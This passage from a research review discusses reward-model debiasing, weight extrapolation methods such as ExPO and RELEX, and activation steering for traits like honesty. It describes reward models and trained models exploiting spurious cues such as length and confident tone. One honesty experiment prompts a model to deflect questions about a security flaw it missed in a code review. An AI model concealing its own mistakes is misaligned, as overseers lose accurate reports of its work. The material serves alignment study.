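A blanket penalty can also train a model to avoid a feature that is sometimes useful. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a more neutral method, which pairs a question with two answers that don't address it and labels the answers a tie. If only one answer has bullet points, the reward model learns to give bullet points no credit when the content is irrelevant.

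It is less clear whether correcting one feature affects the others. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each feature and reported only how that feature changed, so these results can't show whether the model came to rely more on other features. When they pooled the training pairs for three features, preference for the longer version fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%, while performance on RewardBench dropped by about 0.9%. So one round of training can reduce several biases together, although the model still chose the longer version more often than people did (33.7%).

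Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to remove bias without listing the spurious features. They assume that hidden factors produce each response, some relevant to people's intended preferences and some spurious, and they prove that the relevant factors can be recovered without measuring the spurious ones. In their experiments, training a reward model on the recovered factors made it more robust. But the raters who trusted assertive answers meant to reward accuracy, and a method that learns from their choices still needs evidence in the data that they rewarded assertiveness instead.

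Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their corrected reward models only on fixed pairs of answers. They didn't use the reward models to train a language model, the step that revealed the shift from length to confidence.

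## Extrapolating a trained model's weights and activations

The most literal way to push a model further along is to find the direction in which training moved it and move it further that way. Developers can do this with the model's weights or with its activations, the temporary values it computes while it writes. They need a worse reference point and a better one, and they have to assume that continuing past the better one in the same direction will keep improving the model.

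Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, did this with weights. Their method, ExPO, needs two versions of one model. The earlier version has learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, and the later one has had further training on preferences. If θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights of the two versions, the extrapolated model has the weights

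θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

For example, if preference training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and α is 0.5, the new value is 0.53. ExPO involves no further training, so developers only have to choose α.

### Why a small step should help

Let Ω(θ) be how well a model with weights θ matches people's preferences. Over a small step, Ω changes roughly in a straight line, so

Ω(θ₂) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α × slope

Here the slope is the rate at which Ω changes as the weights move from θ₁ in the direction θ₁ − θ₀. If Ω was still rising when training stopped, the slope is positive, and a small enough step in that direction will improve the model. Zheng and colleagues think this is common because a penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point and the reward signal is sparse and noisy.

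Suppose quality along the line is 10 − (x − 1.5)², where x is 0 for the model before preference training and 1 for the model after it. Training then raised quality from 7.75 to 9.75. An α of 0.5 takes the model to the peak, at 10. An α of 1 brings quality back down to 9.75, and an α of 2 brings it to 7.75, no better than before preference training. The straight-line approximation gives 11.75 for an α of 2.

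The argument therefore supports taking a small step but doesn't show how small it must be. As Steiner warned, the step also enlarges every other change that training made, including the change in length.

### Gains on twelve open models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve openly available models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they tried several values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the one whose responses scored highest on a reward model that had not been used to train any of the twelve. They then used AlpacaEval to compare the models' answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline.

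The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long, rose for all twelve models, by between 0.3 and 4.5 points. Tulu 2 70B gained the most, going from 21.2% to 25.7%. For seven of the models the best α was 0.5, the highest value tried, so a larger α might have helped them more.

The raw win rates rose by 4.4 points on average, about twice as much as the length-controlled ones. The gap was widest for InternLM2 20B, whose win rate rose by 10.1 points raw but 2.4 points after controlling for length. This suggests about three quarters of its apparent improvement came from longer answers, which the GPT-4 judge tends to favour, although some of the extra length may have been useful.

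On other tests, the step didn't improve every score. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose for all twelve models. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, six models improved and six got worse. Scores roughly doubled for two versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. A Llama 3 model's score fell from 67.3% to 59.6%, even though the same step raised its length-controlled win rate and its TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points each.

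### Shorter training and longer steps

Zheng and colleagues investigated where the gains come from by training a Zephyr model on different shares of about 61,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Before DPO, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%.

The last column of the table is a rough estimate, based on their figures, of how far the extrapolated model moved in total, measured in full training runs. It assumes that every comparison moves the weights equally far in the same direction. For example, with 20% of the data and an α of 2.5, the total is 0.2 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.7.

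| Share of the data | Win rate after training | Win rate after ExPO | Best α | Total distance, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 25 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 8 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The model trained on 20% of the data gained 8.4 points and overtook the fully trained one. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, reports the same for a model trained for only 20% of the steps.

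The best α varies from 0.3 to 25, but the total distance is always 0.6 to 1.3 times that of a full run. We would expect this if the shorter runs followed much the same path as the full run but stopped early, and ExPO moved them along the rest of it. If so, ExPO mostly recovers improvement that longer training would have produced.

Unfinished training can't be the whole explanation, because the extrapolated 20% model did better than the finished run. Zheng and colleagues think that longer training also teaches the model shortcuts, especially writing longer answers. In the comparisons, preferred responses averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. When they extrapolated the model trained on 40% of the data, even a very small α made its answers much longer, and the gain was only 2.0 points. They saw a similar problem when they used 20% of the data but trained for more rounds or with larger updates.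 These models started from a higher score, but ExPO improved them less, and their answers lengthened sooner.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained with DPO already exaggerate length without ExPO, and that weaker models do so more. A direction taken from such a model will contain some of that exaggeration. But shortcuts don't explain the whole pattern either, since the model trained on all the data gained more from ExPO than the one trained on 40%. There was only one model for each share of the data, so part of this difference may be chance.

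None of these models came close to GPT-4, which labelled the comparisons used to train them. Even the best extrapolated model would lose to the GPT-4 baseline almost four times in five. GPT-4 also judged the test, so some of the gain may reflect its particular biases.

### Pairs of models that fail

Zheng and colleagues also tried four other kinds of model pair, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. None of them benefited.

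- Mistral 7B before and after it learned to follow instructions by imitation. Extrapolation made the responses worse.
- Two instruction-following versions of Mistral 7B that had started from different pretrained models. Extrapolation easily made the model collapse.
- Two releases of OpenChat 3.5 that developers had trained separately from the same pretrained model.
- Google's Gemma 7B and its successor, Gemma 1.1, both trained on preferences. Google had not disclosed whether they shared a starting point after pretraining.

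The first pair most closely matches Steiner's idea of fine-tuning a model on good writing and amplifying the difference, and the result fits his expectation of trouble. Zheng and colleagues suggest that imitation doesn't directly optimise for preferences, so the change it makes may not point towards better responses. Also, once a model has learned to write like its examples, pushing it further can only overshoot them.

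The OpenChat and Gemma pairs show that extrapolation can fail even when the second model is later and better. If two models were trained separately from a common ancestor, performance may peak partway along the straight line between their weights and already be falling at the better model. Going further would then make the model worse. For the same reason, developers can't simply subtract last year's model from this year's and add the difference again.

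### Whether extrapolation can pass the end of a finished run

If ExPO works by completing unfinished training, it should help much less when a model is already fully trained. Reinforcement learning on mathematics is a good way to test this, because a program can grade the answers and researchers can keep training until the score stops rising.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, trained three Qwen models this way for 500 steps, by which time their accuracy had levelled off. They then tried to predict the final weights from the start of each run. Within each block of weights, they found the single direction that accounted for most of the change. The weights moved along it at a nearly constant rate, so the researchers extrapolated that movement. Using only the first 15% to 20% of the steps, their method, RELEX, produced models that scored 71.6%, 85.6% and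 87.4% on the MATH test, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% for the full runs. Models produced by ExPO from the same early steps scored 3 to 4 points below the full runs.

They also extended the line to step 1,000, twice the length of the real run, after fitting it to between 50 and 125 early steps. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Model | Before training | Full run | Best extrapolation, any step | Worst extrapolation at step 1,000 |
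|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 88.5% | 88.0% | 22.7% |

Even when the best result for each model is picked after the fact, the extended line never beats the full run by more than 0.2 points. Extending it further could leave two of the three models worse than before training. Replacing the straight line with a neural network gave the smallest model a score of 72.1%, still only slightly higher. On five harder sets of competition problems, RELEX did a little better than full training for the two smaller models and a little worse for the largest. Extrapolation therefore seems to reach the point where training was heading early, without going past it.

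Other studies of the same kind of training had similar results. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that forecasting later updates from early ones made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping most of the performance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, extended a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300. Accuracy on a mathematics competition peaked around step 900 and then fell. The researchers explain that any error in the estimated direction grows as the line is extended further.

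They reduced this error by alternating extrapolation with real training, which corrects the direction before the model strays too far. With 100 extrapolated steps after every 20 real ones, the model needed 180 real steps to match what ordinary training reached in 1,100. At equal numbers of real steps, the method's average score was about 2 points higher than ordinary training's after 400 and 800 steps, but only 1 point higher after 1,200, when training had converged. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies the same idea to preference training by adding an extrapolation step between rounds of training on newly ranked responses. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.78 points, to 31.73%.

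In one result, an extrapolated model did outperform a trained one. Wang and colleagues also extended the trend in the model's outputs, the scores it gives to each possible next token, without changing its weights. The average score across four tests rose from 44.8% to 46.7%. They attribute the gain to avoiding the instability that sets in late in reinforcement learning. If so, extrapolation recovered improvement that the training run was on course to make but lost when it became unstable.

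A modest step along the line can recover improvement that training left unfinished or spoiled with noise, but this does not show that extrapolation can go beyond what the training signal could identify. If raters mistake a confident tone for sound legal advice, a training run that stops halfway has learned half of the confidence they reward, and extrapolating from it will add the other half without adding legal judgement.

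A direct test would extrapolate from a finished preference-training run and have people who know more than the original raters judge the results. These follow-ups come closest to that in mathematics, where the signal is whether an answer is right, and they used small open models. None of them tested how extrapolation would affect the general quality of a current frontier model.

### Turning up a trait while the model writes

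Activation steering applies the same arithmetic to a model's activations. To find a direction for honesty, researchers subtract the model's average activations during dishonest responses from its average during honest ones. They then add a multiple of that difference to the activations at some layer, and can change the multiple at any moment. According to fits in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the effect isn't simply proportional to the multiple, so the effect of a small multiple doesn't reliably predict the effect of a large one.

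Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried steering strengths from 1 to 20 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They extracted directions for 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of famous people, using the method from Anthropic's work on persona vectors. An AI judge rated each response for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

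As steering strength increased, the trait became stronger, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, even before the trait peaked, and approached zero at the highest strengths. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44 out of 100 with steering and about 80 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in a prompt. The steered model often wrote about the trait instead of answering the question. Directions extracted from more examples worked at higher strengths, which suggests that a cleaner direction can be pushed further.

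Steering worked about as well as prompting for personality traits but much worse for public figures, with trait scores of 51 versus 89. It did particularly badly with roles such as a doctor or Marie Curie. Bas and Novak think that steering can amplify a tendency but can't bring in knowledge that the model isn't already using. This matters for the hopeful view because Sutskever suggested asking in words for a person of great insight, and steering along an "insight" direction may draw on much less of what such a person knows.

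Steering a model towards a good trait can also seriously damage its ability. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) used a commercial tool, Auto Steer, to steer two Llama models towards 14 behaviours, without varying the strength, while the models answered 171 multiple-choice exam questions. The smaller model scored 66% when prompted for the behaviour and 46% when steered, while the larger one scored 87% and 73%. When steered to be educational and accessible, the smaller model scored 24.7%, about the same as guessing. Many of its responses contradicted themselves, and some were marked wrong because they never gave an answer in the required form, so part of the drop reflects garbled output rather than lost knowledge.

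### Steering only where a response falls short

Newer methods try to avoid this damage by steering less often. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In its honesty tests, a prompt tells the model about a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and instructs it to deflect questions about the mistake. The researchers then steer the model back towards honesty.

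They compared uniform steering, which adds the same amount at every token, with two selective methods, which change only the tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary between honest and dishonest activity. One method moves each of these tokens to a chosen point on the honest side, and the other moves each one further the more dishonest it looks.

At the best settings for Llama, all three methods brought honesty to about 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence in the high 80s. But the researchers chose those settings to keep the text coherent. In similar tests of compassion, strong uniform steering made coherence collapse when applied beyond layer 30 of 80. Uniform steering also reduced general ability the most, and in longer conversations it made the model repeat itself within and across replies. The selective methods caused much less repetition and mostly preserved ability.

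These experiments mainly restore honesty that the model would normally show but that the malicious prompt had suppressed. The same direction also raised scores on MASK, a separate honesty test, so ordinary training may have left some honesty unused, much as it left some improvement for ExPO to recover. The selective methods do less harm than uniform steering partly because they stop steering once a token looks honest enough. For the same reason, they aren't suited to producing a response more honest than any the model has already shown.
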